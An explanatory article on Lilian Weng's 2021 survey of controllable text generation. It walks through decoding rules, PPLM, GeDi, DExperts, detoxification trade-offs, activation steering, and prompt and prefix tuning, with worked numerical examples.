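# Lilian Weng's survey "Controllable Neural Text Generation" (2021)

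## What the post is and the problem it sets out

"Controllable Neural Text Generation" is a long technical post that the AI researcher Lilian Weng published on her blog, Lil'Log, in January 2021. It surveys ways to make a language model produce text with chosen properties, such as a given topic or tone. A language model is a network that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens so far. The post starts from a base model, which is trained only to predict the next token.

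Weng dates the post 2 January 2021 and lists a reading time of 42 minutes. She revised it three times that year. On 1 February she added several works and corrected typos. On 26 May she added P-tuning and Prompt Tuning, two methods that train vectors to stand in for the words of a prompt. On 19 September she added unlikelihood training, which teaches a model to give unwanted tokens a low probability. The online version therefore includes material added after January 2021, and anyone using it to date an idea needs to check the revision lines first.

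Weng was changing jobs inside OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models, when the post came out. She says in OpenAI's *The power of continuous learning* (2022) that she spent her first two and a half years there on the robotics team and led the Applied AI Research team from the beginning of 2021. OpenAI listed her as Head of Safety Systems in May 2024. She later co-founded Thinking Machines Lab and, as Constantin reported in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (2026), returned to OpenAI in July 2026 to work on using AI models to build better ones.

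Weng has kept the blog, which she calls her "learning notes", since 2017. She told OpenAI that she started it because she could no longer keep the papers she had read organized, and because she thinks teaching something correctly is the best way to learn it. The post fits that description, since it explains other people's methods, reproduces their figures and reports no new experiments. Weng gives her own opinions in asides, such as her expectation that research on automatic prompt design would grow. A month earlier, *Exploring Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (Prabhumoye, Black and Salakhutdinov, 2020) had surveyed the same field for an academic conference, and it already described a large body of prior work.

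### Why a base model is hard to direct

Weng (January 2021) illustrates the problem with the example of using a language model to write reading material for children. The stories should be safe, educational and easy to understand. A base model can produce stories, but it offers little control over their topic, style or sentiment.

The reason lies in what the model learns. It treats the probability of a whole text $x$ as a product of next-token probabilities:

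$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before it. During training, developers adjust the model's weights $\theta$, the numbers inside the network, to make this loss as small as possible over a huge collection of text:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the token that came next. To generate text, a program picks one token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

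Nothing in that sum refers to reading age or tone. The model learns such properties to the extent that they help with prediction (after two paragraphs of horror, more horror is likely), but the user can't control them directly. A user of a plain base model can set only the opening text, and Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) considered such prompts only a rough guide to what follows. Their paper, *CTRL*, describes a model they trained with a descriptive label in front of each text.

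Weng describes three ways to better control a language model's output. Developers can guide decoding, the procedure that picks tokens from the model's probabilities, and select the outputs they want. They can design the prompt. Or they can fine-tune, which means training a pretrained model further so that its weights change; Weng also includes training small added layers in this category. Guided decoding adds computation for every token the model generates, whereas most of the work of fine-tuning happens before the model is used. A hand-written prompt adds almost no computation, but finding a good one can take a lot of trial and error. Weng writes that each method has pros and cons and that model steerability "is still an open research question".

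The introduction to "Controllable Neural Text Generation" is about attributes of output, and its mention of children's stories is the closest it comes to safety. Readers often take the post for a survey of precursors to alignment training, the further training that makes a model behave as people want, but Weng herself made that connection later. In March 2021 she published a post on toxic output that called for strong safety control over generation. In December 2022 she told OpenAI that alignment and safety were the most urgent challenges in AI and might, to some extent, both be a matter of "controllability or steerability". Her 2023 posts on prompt engineering and adversarial attacks both refer back to the 2021 survey, and in the second she describes an attack on a model as a way of controlling it to produce unsafe content.

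OpenAI, where Weng worked, had decided in October 2020 to stop its robotics research. A spokesperson told VentureBeat, for *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, that reinforcement learning with human feedback was among the approaches bringing faster progress. The survey therefore appeared after OpenAI had taken up such training but before it became standard.

### From scores to words

All three routes end in the same final step, in which the model turns scores into probabilities and a program picks a token. The raw score of a token is its logit. The softmax function converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities, and a setting called temperature, $T$, controls how sharply they favour the highest scores:

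$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

In a made-up example, a model continuing a children's story has reached "The bear reached for the" and has only three tokens to choose from: "honey" with a logit of 2, "branch" with 1 and "knife" with 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing by a temperature of 0.5 doubles every logit, and the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At a given temperature, the probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. A gap of 1 makes one token 2.7 times as likely as another at temperature 1, and 7.4 times as likely at temperature 0.5.

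Temperature controls how predictable the text is but not what it is about, because it cannot change how the model ranks the tokens. Lowering it made "knife" rarer, which suits a children's story, only because the model already ranked "knife" last. If the story had been a thriller up to that point, "knife" might have ranked first, and the same setting would have made it more common.

Greedy search always takes the most probable token, which is what sampling approaches as the temperature goes to zero. It suits questions with one right answer. Keskar and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking for the capital of Australia. A well-trained model puts most of its probability on Canberra but some on Melbourne, Sydney and other cities, so sampling will sometimes produce a wrong answer even though the model rated the right one most probable. On longer texts, however, greedy search tends to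 repeat phrases or whole sentences, even with large and well-trained models.

Beam search keeps a fixed number (the beam width) of partial texts. At each step, it extends each of them by every possible token and keeps only the most probable results. Suppose the first token can be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy search picks A and ends with a text of probability 0.30. Beam search with a width of two keeps both A and B, so it finds the text that begins with B, which has probability 0.36.

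More probable text is not necessarily better. Weng reproduces a comparison by Ari Holtzman and colleagues (2019) in which the tokens people write vary far more in probability than those beam search selects, and are surprising much more often. She also reports, from work by Clara Meister and colleagues (2020) on machine translation, that the output of ordinary beam search gets worse as the beam widens. To explain why narrow beams work, Meister's group drew on a hypothesis from linguistics that people prefer sentences with evenly spread surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of a token's probability. They proposed that a narrow beam happens to favour such sentences and that widening it removes this advantage. When they added a penalty for uneven or high surprisal, much of the loss in quality from wide beams disappeared.

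Sampling avoids the repetition but brings back the risk of choosing very unlikely tokens. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, and the many poor candidates can add up to a noticeable share of the probability. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and samples from those. With $k = 2$ in the bear story, "knife" drops out and the probabilities of the other two tokens rise to 0.73 and 0.27.

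Top-k sampling has a weakness, which is that $k$ stays the same whatever the distribution looks like. Five candidates are too many when the next word is the capital of Australia, but too few when it is the first word of a story. Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p, which adds up token probabilities from the highest down until the total passes a threshold, and keeps the tokens it has counted. With a threshold of 0.9 at temperature 1, it keeps "honey" and "branch", because "honey" alone reaches 0.67 and the two together reach 0.91. With a threshold of 0.85, it still keeps both at temperature 1, but it keeps only "honey" at temperature 0.5, because the lower temperature shifts more probability to the most likely token.

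| Rule | "honey" | "branch" | "knife" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Greedy search | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2, temperature 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.9, temperature 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |

### The repetition penalty

Keskar and colleagues wanted the accuracy of greedy search without the loops. Their penalised sampling divides the logit of every token that has already appeared by a number $\theta$:

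$$p_i = \frac{\exp\left(z_i/(T \cdot I_i)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(z_j/(T \cdot I_j)\right)}, \qquad I_i = \theta \text{ if token } i \text{ has appeared, otherwise } 1$$

They found that greedy search with $\theta$ at about 1.2 balanced truthfulness and low repetition well, but said the method works only if the model has learned a reliable enough distribution. If "honey" has already appeared in the bear story, its logit falls from 2 to 1.67 and its probability at temperature 1 from 0.67 to 0.59, but greedy search would still choose it. The penalty changes the choice only when another token is close behind, such as one with a logit of 1.8.

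The formula is flawed because it makes a repeated token more likely when its logit is negative. Subtracting 3 from each of the three logits gives −1, −2 and −3, and leaves the probabilities unchanged because the gaps between the logits are the same. But dividing −1 by 1.2 raises it to −0.83, which increases the probability of "honey" from 0.67 to 0.70.

The problem also arose in practice. A contributor to the software library of Hugging Face (2019), a company that distributes open-source language models, pointed out that the logits of GPT-2, the original GPT and XLNet tend to be negative. The maintainers merged a correction on 25 December 2019, rather than leave the code alone and warn users to apply the penalty only to CTRL. The corrected program multiplies negative logits by the penalty and divides positive ones by it. In the shifted example, "honey" then falls to 0.62, which is the right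 direction but differs from the 0.59 of the original example, so the strength of the penalty still depends on where the logits lie. Weng's post, a year later, gives the original division without the correction. A copy of the Hugging Face code that the GitHub user wassname posted as *hf transformers repetition penalty* (2026) still includes the penalty, with a link to the CTRL paper.

### Measuring how far control moves a model

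None of these rules includes any information about what the user wants. Methods that do add such information can push too hard, and produce text that is full of the right words and barely readable. Several methods in the survey therefore limit how far they move the model from its original distribution, and they measure the distance with the KL divergence. For a distribution $P$ and a reference $Q$ it is

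$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The sum is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as $P$ puts more probability on tokens that are unlikely under $Q$. For the bear story, taking the distribution at temperature 0.5 as $P$ and the one at temperature 1 as $Q$ gives 0.12, using natural logarithms. Swapping them gives 0.16, so the order matters and the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The order matters most when one distribution gives a token zero probability. The divergence is infinite if $P$ gives any probability to a token that has none under $Q$. Nucleus sampling removes "knife" completely, but with the original distribution as $Q$ the divergence is only 0.09, because the two remaining tokens were already likely.

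### Headings and mechanisms

The three routes are clear enough as ideas, but the post's headings do not always follow them. Weng introduces decoding strategies as those that alter the output without modifying any model weights. She puts PPLM and GeDi under fine-tuning, although both are decoding methods by that definition. PPLM adjusts a model's internal activations during generation, and GeDi uses a smaller model to re-weight each next token.

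Weng has some reason to place PPLM and GeDi under fine-tuning, since GeDi uses a fine-tuned smaller model and some versions of PPLM need a trained classifier. But in both cases the large model that writes the text keeps its weights, and the control acts during generation. Whether a method involves training is also a poor guide to where other methods belong. Trainable greedy decoding, which Weng places under decoding, trains a separate network to adjust the main model's internal states, and most of the newer prompt methods train something too. CTRL comes under fine-tuning although, as Weng notes, it was trained from scratch. It is more useful to group methods by what differs when the model writes: its weights, the input it reads, or the way its computation becomes a choice of token. By that test PPLM and GeDi belong with guided decoding, and developers can attach either to a model they cannot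 retrain, provided they can reach its activations (for PPLM) or its next-token probabilities (for GeDi).

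## Steering a fixed model while it generates

Guided decoding lets developers control a large model's output without retraining it for each new topic or tone. They can combine several properties in one text and set the strength of each when they generate it. *Hafez* (Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues, 2017) describes a poetry generator that put these controls on a web page as sliders.

A Hafez user supplies a topic. The program chooses rhyme words, fixes the metre, and fills in the lines by beam search with a small language model. When it considers adding a word $w$ to a partial poem $b$, it computes

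$$\text{score}(w, b) = \text{score}(b) + \log P(w) + \sum_i \lambda_i f_i(w)$$

Here $\text{score}(b)$ is the total so far, $P(w)$ is the model's probability for the word, each $f_i$ measures a feature, and $\lambda_i$ is the weight on that feature. The features cover words the user requests or bans, curse words, repetition, alliteration, word length, closeness to the topic, sentiment and concreteness. Hafez gives a requested word a weight of 5. Because the formula adds logarithms, this has the same effect as multiplying the word's probability by 148. When one user asked for more positive sentiment and alliteration in a poem about love, Hafez changed "A lonely part of you and me tonight" to "A lovely dream of you and me tonight".

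Ghazvininejad and colleagues tested the sliders in 62 online tasks. Each participant rated a default poem, then adjusted the settings to make at least five more. In 71% of the tasks, at least one adjusted poem got a higher rating than the default. That is weak evidence by itself, since one of five new poems might well beat the default by luck, and participants may favour poems they helped to make. But when 18 other people compared the default poems with those reported as best, they agreed with the original ranking 72% of the time.

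Ari Holtzman and colleagues (2018) replaced hand-made features like these with trained discriminators, models that score properties such as relevance and repetition.

### PPLM: shifting the internal state

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, set out the principle behind most later work on this route. A base model gives $p(x)$, the probability of a text $x$. An attribute model, which is a separate model or word list that scores how well a text shows a wanted property, gives $p(a \mid x)$, the probability that the text has attribute $a$. Bayes' rule combines them into the distribution the user wants:

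$$p(x \mid a) = \frac{p(a \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(a)} \propto p(a \mid x)\,p(x)$$

The term $p(a)$ drops out because it is the same for every text. Neither model needs to know about the other, so a developer can pair one large language model with any number of attribute models. However, no program can score every possible text, so PPLM approximates the result one token at a time. It works on the vectors that the model stores for the tokens it has already read, which Dathathri's group call the history, $H$. For each new token, the program does the following:

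1. It runs the model forward to get next-token probabilities, and the attribute model scores them.
2. It works backward to find the gradient, the direction in which a small change to $H$ would raise the attribute score fastest, and shifts $H$ that way. It usually repeats this 3 to 10 times.
3. It runs the model forward again from the shifted history and samples a token from the new probabilities.

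Each repetition of the second step updates the shift $\Delta H$ by

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha \, \frac{\nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step and $\gamma$ controls how far the program evens out large and small gradients. Setting the strength to zero gives back the original model.

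The simplest attribute model is a list of words about a topic. Its score is the logarithm of the total probability the language model assigns to those words, and it needs no training. For properties that a list can't capture well, Dathathri's group trained a one-layer classifier on the language model's internal vectors. Their sentiment classifier has about 4,000 parameters, compared with 345 million in the version of GPT-2 it steers.

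PPLM has two protections against pushing so hard that the text becomes unreadable. The first adds a term to the update that keeps the KL divergence between the shifted and original next-token distributions small. The second mixes the two distributions before sampling:

$$p_{\text{final}} \propto p_{\text{shifted}}^{\,g} \; p_{\text{original}}^{\,1-g}$$

with $g$ usually between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose the shift raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5. With $g$ at 0.9 the mixture gives it 0.27 before rescaling, while a token at 0.5 in both distributions keeps its 0.5. The original model can therefore hold back an odd choice, but at these settings it can't veto one.

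To test topic control, Dathathri and colleagues generated 420 passages with each version of the system, covering seven topics and 20 openings. Nine professional annotators compared the passages in pairs, with three annotators judging each pair, without knowing which version had produced each passage. They judged 11.1% of ordinary GPT-2 passages to be on topic. Generating several ordinary passages and keeping the one that the attribute model scored highest raised this only to 15.8%. Shifting the history raised it to 46.9%. Doing both raised it to 51.7%, while average fluency fell from 3.60 for ordinary GPT-2 to 3.52 on a five-point scale.

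The PPLM group also tried a method close to that of Hafez, which multiplied the probability of each listed word by 11. It scored 35.7% in a direct comparison, against 47.8% for PPLM. The group attributes the difference to multiplication promoting only the listed words, whereas a shift in the model's internal state also promotes related ones. In a passage steered towards science, for example, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before any word from the list.

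For sentiment, by contrast, choosing the best of several ordinary passages did slightly better (41.5%) than shifting the history (39.6%), probably because GPT-2 already writes plenty of negative sentences. The shift alone also cut fluency from 3.54 to 2.79. The two methods together reached 73.7%, with fluency at 3.29.

Control was uneven across topics:

| Topic | On topic, ordinary GPT-2 | On topic, PPLM with selection |
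|---|---|---|
| Computers | 8.3% | 64.4% |
| Politics | 20.0% | 69.4% |
| Religion | 5.2% | 54.2% |
| Space | 7.2% | 45.0% |
| Science | 24.4% | 61.7% |
| Legal | 6.7% | 40.6% |
| Military | 4.4% | 27.2% |

Computers gained more than any other topic in the annotators' figures, even though Dathathri's group name computers and space as hard topics, and religion, science and politics as easy ones. Weng repeats this classification. Military did worst by a wide margin. Each figure is based on only 60 passages, so small differences mean little.

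### GeDi: comparing two labels

PPLM is slow because it runs the large model forward and backward several times for each token. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) instead steers the large model with a smaller one. It fine-tunes a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters on texts that each begin with a control code, a descriptive label like those used to train CTRL, and then uses it to guide a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters.

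At each step, the program runs the small model once with the wanted label $c$ and once with the unwanted label $\bar{c}$. This gives the probability of each candidate text under both labels, and Bayes' rule turns the comparison into a probability that the text is of the wanted kind:

$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c)}{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c) + P(\bar{c})\,P(x_{1:t} \mid \bar{c})}$$

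In practice, Krause's group also adjust for the length of the text. The program then re-weights the large model's probabilities, with $\omega$ as the strength of control:

$$P_\omega(x_t) \propto P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\, P(c \mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}$$

Suppose the story about the bear has turned into a thriller, and the large model now gives "knife" a probability of 0.5, "branch" 0.3 and "honey" 0.2. The small model rates the resulting texts' suitability for children at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. At a weight of 1, the program multiplies each probability by its rating to get 0.05, 0.18 and 0.18, then divides these products by their sum, 0.41.

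| Weight | "knife" | "branch" | "honey" | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Unlike a lower temperature, this changes which token ranks first. It also takes the model further from its original distribution as the weight rises.

GeDi takes little compute because two runs of the small model score every token in the vocabulary. An ordinary classifier would need a separate run for each candidate token, and a typical model has more than 20,000. Krause and colleagues measured 0.060 seconds per token for the large model alone, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM at ten updates per token, so GeDi was about 33 times as fast as PPLM.

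Comparing two labels also cancels what they have in common. The sentiment guide was trained on film reviews, so it gave words such as "cinematic" a high probability under both labels. When it continued book openings by itself, with a positive label, annotators thought 61% of the continuations resembled film reviews. When it guided the larger GPT-2, the share was 2%, and the positivity rating rose from 3.18 without guidance to 3.65 on a five-point scale. PPLM scored 3.53. GeDi's advantage was larger when steering toward negative text, where it scored 1.98 and PPLM 2.62.

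### The price of stronger control

The main objection to this approach is that stronger control damages the text, as some of PPLM's own samples show. With the prompt "The pizza", the topic of space, and the control strength at two or three times its usual setting, PPLM generated text about "space listings on the space site space.space".

In *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) found this trade-off in all four systems they tested, including PPLM and GeDi. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability. In their sentiment test, perplexity rose by about 14 points for PPLM and about 8 for GeDi with each 10-percentage-point rise in the chance that a text was positive. The test was hard because the texts began with "My dog died" or "The food is awful".

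Gu's group attribute the problem to the attribute model steering at every position, even where no suitable word fits. When PPLM steered "The potato" towards military topics, it reached a point where GPT-2's top candidates were words like "vegetables" and "crops". The steering produced "war" instead, so the text described the potato as one of the world's first war weapons, and it soon degenerated into "it was war war for war".

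Their remedy multiplies the strength of control by a factor that depends on the position:

$$f = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{w \in W} P(w \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $W$ is a list of words that express the attribute and $\tau$ is a threshold. The push grows if the language model gives those words a total probability above the threshold, and shrinks otherwise. With this change, PPLM raised perplexity by 6 points instead of 14, and GeDi by 4 instead of 8. The method depends on a good word list. Gu and colleagues found military topics harder than others because words like "tank" and "company" also have everyday meanings, and they expect the method to work less well for styles such as clickbait that a word list can't capture.

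The change helped most with toxic language, because the push only needs to be strong where the model is about to produce a toxic word, and the program can leave the rest of the text almost untouched. For each 10-point fall in the chance of toxicity, PPLM's perplexity rose by about 10 points without the change and by less than 1 with it, but this test used only two openings.

### DExperts and its replication

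A year earlier, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, had reduced the cost to fluency in another way. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic comments (the expert) and another on toxic comments (the anti-expert), then combined the logits of both with those of the untouched base model:

$$\tilde{P}(x_t) = \text{softmax}\left(z_t + \alpha\,(z_t^{+} - z_t^{-})\right)$$

Where the expert and anti-expert agree, the base model's logit is unchanged. If the expert's logit for a token is one higher than the anti-expert's, then with $\alpha = 2$, the value the researchers used, steering multiplies that token's probability by 7.4 relative to a token on which the two agree. The program applies nucleus sampling to the base model's distribution before combining the logits, so steering can only choose among tokens that were already plausible under the base model.

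Liu's group tested the systems on 10,000 harmless openings (1,000 for PPLM, because it requires so much computation). Each system generated 25 continuations per opening, which the group scored with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater from Google's Jigsaw unit. The table shows the chance that at least one of the 25 was rated toxic.

| System | Chance of a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
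|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.58 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.02 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.41 |

DExperts reduced toxicity more than GeDi did, and reduced fluency much less. PPLM barely reduced toxicity in this comparison, although its developers had used it to cut toxic output after adversarial prompts from 63.6% to 4.6%. Human raters found DExperts and plain GPT-2 equally fluent, and they rated DExperts as the less toxic of the two 10% more often than they rated GPT-2 so.

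DExperts can also steer a model to which developers have only limited access. With a version of GPT-3 whose interface revealed only the 100 most probable tokens, it cut the probability of a toxic continuation from 0.515 to 0.111. It matched GeDi after about three minutes of training its expert and anti-expert on a dataset with only about 650 toxic comments.

There is still a trade-off between control and fluency. When Liu and colleagues steered openings that normally led to negative text, only 36% of the continuations were positive, and perplexity in the positive-steering test was 45.83, compared with 29.28 for GPT-2. In the comparison by Gu's group, DExperts had the smallest rise in perplexity of the four systems for a given gain in positivity, but the rise was still about 6 points for each 10-point gain.

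Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the toxicity test with the smallest GPT-2, scoring one continuation per opening. Without DExperts, 4.2% of continuations were toxic; with it, none were. They then tested DExperts on openings from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that express prejudice without slurs, and 1.5% of the continuations failed. They call this brittleness, but they did not run GPT-2 on ToxiGen without DExperts, so the result doesn't show how much the method helped there. They also acknowledge that Perspective API is poor at recognising implied hate, so the true failure rate may be higher.

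The delay is a more serious problem for practical use. Generation took 2.0 seconds with DExperts and 0.2 without. Running three models of the same size should take about three times as long, so some of the tenfold slowdown probably comes from the implementation. On ToxiGen the time rose to 3.2 seconds. Outputs there could run to 30 tokens instead of 20, which alone would account for a rise to about 3.0 seconds. Surana's group attribute the increase to the difficulty of the openings, but DExperts does the same calculation for every token, however hard the opening is.

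### Side effects of detoxification

Most of these toxicity results depend on an automatic rater. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues examined what happens when developers optimise for its scores. They filtered toxic documents out of the training data, steered generation and discarded outputs that a classifier flagged. On harmless prompts, combining these methods cut the measured probability of toxicity to a seventeenth of the best earlier result.

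Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen, but as detoxification grew stronger, their average toxicity rating for the texts that Perspective API still scored as highly toxic dropped to nearly zero. Many of these texts were false alarms set off by the mention of a group. For one detoxified model, 30.2% of the high-scoring texts contained the word "gay". Small differences in Perspective API scores between strongly detoxified systems are therefore weak evidence that one is less toxic than another.

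Detoxification also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. The loss rose with the strength of the intervention, and rose more for African-American English than for White-aligned English. The standard model was already worse at predicting African-American English, probably because its training data contained so little of it. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* reports a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African-American English, against 4.77 on tweets in White-aligned English. Welbl and colleagues found similar gaps for text about women and some ethnic groups, including Hispanic Americans. Human evaluations showed no notable decline in grammar or comprehensibility, so a developer who checked only the quality of the output could miss the worse predictions.

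*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reached the same conclusion about dialect and warned that speakers of African-American English might have to switch to White-aligned English to get good service from a detoxified system. It raised the same concern about sentiment control, because sentiment datasets are often biased against some racial groups. A steered model can inherit any prejudice in the model that steers it. Weng's March 2021 post on toxic output came out before both papers.

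### From PPLM to activation steering

PPLM calculates a new shift for every token. Activation steering, a later technique, adds a vector that developers have prepared in advance to the model's internal state $h$:

$$h' = h + c\,v$$

The vector $v$ stands for a property, and the number $c$ sets its strength. Adding a vector takes almost no compute, and generation needs no backward pass.

Subramani and colleagues (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, cite Weng's survey and sort earlier work much as she did. Turner and colleagues (2023) introduced Activation Addition, which builds its vector from the difference between the model's internal states on two contrasting prompts. They call PPLM an early antecedent. A related method, AurA, dampens individual neurons according to how well their activity distinguishes toxic from non-toxic text. Surana's group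 cite an up to 2.2-fold reduction in toxicity with a perplexity increase of only 0.72.

Adding a fixed vector at every token takes less computation than PPLM, which recalculates its push as the text develops. But the vector pushes equally hard whether or not the next word is a good place to express the property, a fault Gu's group found in earlier systems.

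## Steering through the text the model reads

A developer can steer a model through its input without changing its weights or adding anything to its decoding. So one copy of the model can write a children's story for one user and summarise news for another, even in the same batch of requests. Most of the work is in writing or training the prompt, which is done once. A prompt in plain words doesn't require access to the model's activations or token probabilities.

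Training a prompt instead of the whole model can save a lot of storage. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) gives the size of the largest T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, as 42 GiB. A developer who fine-tunes it separately for 100 tasks has to store 100 copies of that size. With prompt tuning, the developer stores one copy of the model and a trained prompt of 20,480 numbers for each task, which takes about 80 KiB at four bytes per number.

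The difficulty is finding a prompt that works, since small changes in wording can change the result a lot.

### Searching for trigger words

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, replaced trial and error with an automatic search. They used BERT and RoBERTa, models that fill in a blank in a text instead of continuing it. To classify a film review, their program gives the model the review, a few trigger words that are the same for every review, and a blank. It then adds up the probabilities of the words that stand for each answer:

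$$p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}}) = \sum_{w \in V_y} p(\text{blank} = w \mid x_{\text{prompt}})$$

Here $V_y$ is the set of words that represent answer $y$, such as "marvelous" for a positive review. The search selects trigger words that give the correct answers a high probability, and therefore a low loss.

Testing every word in the vocabulary at every position would take far too many runs of the model, so the program uses the gradient to estimate which swaps are worth testing. A model reads each word as a vector, called its embedding. If $e_{\text{old}}$ is the embedding of the current trigger word and $e_w$ that of a possible replacement, the swap changes the log-probability of the correct answer by roughly

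$$(e_w - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla \log p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}})$$

The search then repeats these steps:

1. It runs the model forward and backward on a batch of labelled examples to get the gradient at one trigger position.
2. It multiplies the gradient by the embedding of every word in the vocabulary and keeps the words with the highest products (10 or 100 of them in the film-review test). It can ignore $e_{\text{old}}$, which is the same for every candidate.
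3. It puts each of these words into the prompt, runs the model again, and keeps the best prompt.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the current word were at (1, 0), and the gradient were (0.2, 0.5). Moving to a word at (2, 0) should raise the log-probability by 0.2, and moving to one at (1, 1) should raise it by 0.5, which multiplies the probability by about 1.65. These estimates are reliable only for small moves, and replacing a word is a large move, so the program checks the candidates in the third step.

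On film reviews, the search raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 85.2% with a hand-written prompt to 91.4%, and BERT's from 63.2% to 82.3%. Fine-tuning did better, reaching 96.7% for RoBERTa and 93.5% for BERT. The best trigger words for RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", a sequence that a person would be unlikely to think of and that readers can't interpret.

Weng reports that AutoPrompt beats fine-tuning when there is little training data, which is only partly right. Shin and colleagues found a bug in the figures they first published, and in the corrected ones fine-tuning does better on sentiment. AutoPrompt can still do better at judging whether one sentence follows from another, including with only ten training examples. All these tests are of classification, so they provide little evidence of how well trigger words control the style or topic of a longer text.

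### Trained vectors in place of words

A search over words can use only the embeddings already in the vocabulary. A soft prompt removes this restriction by using trained vectors in place of prompt words, while the model's weights stay fixed. Li and Liang (2021) tried this in *Prefix-Tuning* partly because, in their early experiments, only GPT-3 could follow plain instructions, such as to summarise a table in one sentence. GPT-2 and BART, another pretrained model, failed.

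Prefix-tuning places its vectors in front of the input at every layer of the network. With $h_i$ as the model's internal state at position $i$,

$$h_i = \begin{cases} P_\theta[i] & \text{if } i \text{ is in the prefix} \\ \text{LM}_\phi(z_i, h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $z_i$ is the token at that position. The program reads the states in the prefix directly from a trained table, $P_\theta$. The fixed model, $\text{LM}_\phi$, computes all the later states, and each of them can draw on the prefix as if it were earlier text. Training changes only $P_\theta$. Li and Liang found that adjusting the table directly was unstable, so they generated it from a smaller table through an extra network, which they discarded after training.

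In the 345-million-parameter GPT-2, each prefix position consists of two vectors of 1,024 numbers in each of 24 layers, or 49,152 numbers in total. Li and Liang trained 250,000 parameters to turn tables about restaurants into sentences, which is equivalent to about five positions and less than 0.1% of the model.

The first three rows of the table below use BLEU and the last uses ROUGE-L. Both measure overlap with texts that people wrote, and a higher score is better.

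| Test | Fine-tuning | Prefix-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant descriptions | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| Encyclopedia facts, categories seen in training | 64.2 | 62.9 |
| Encyclopedia facts, new categories | 27.7 | 45.6 |
| News summaries | 37.25 | 35.05 |

Much of prefix-tuning's large advantage on new categories comes from a poor result for fine-tuning at this model size. With the next larger GPT-2, the gap shrank from 17.9 points to 4.6. Prefix-tuning also beat fine-tuning by 2.9 BLEU points on average with only 50 to 500 training examples. On news summaries it did worse than fine-tuning, scoring 36.05 even with a prefix 20 times as large.

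When Li and Liang trained vectors only at the input layer, their best BLEU score on the restaurant task fell from 69.7 to 62.2, so Weng describes the input layer as not expressive enough. Three months later, Lester and colleagues showed that whether it is expressive enough depends on the size of the model. Their method, prompt tuning, trains only the input vectors. Each vector in the largest T5 has 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of five positions has the 20,480 parameters mentioned above.

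On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, prompt tuning scored well below fine-tuning with small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and the two were level at 11 billion parameters. Five prompts for the largest model averaged 90.5, and combining their answers by vote raised the score to 91.3. Even a single-position prompt worked well at that size, which suggests that a larger model needs less guidance to do a task it has mostly learned already.

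Freezing the model also seems to protect what it has learned. Lester's group trained models on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested them on questions from other sources. On questions from school textbooks, prompt tuning scored 66.8 and fine-tuning scored 54.3. The other differences were small, and fine-tuning was slightly ahead on two of the six new datasets.

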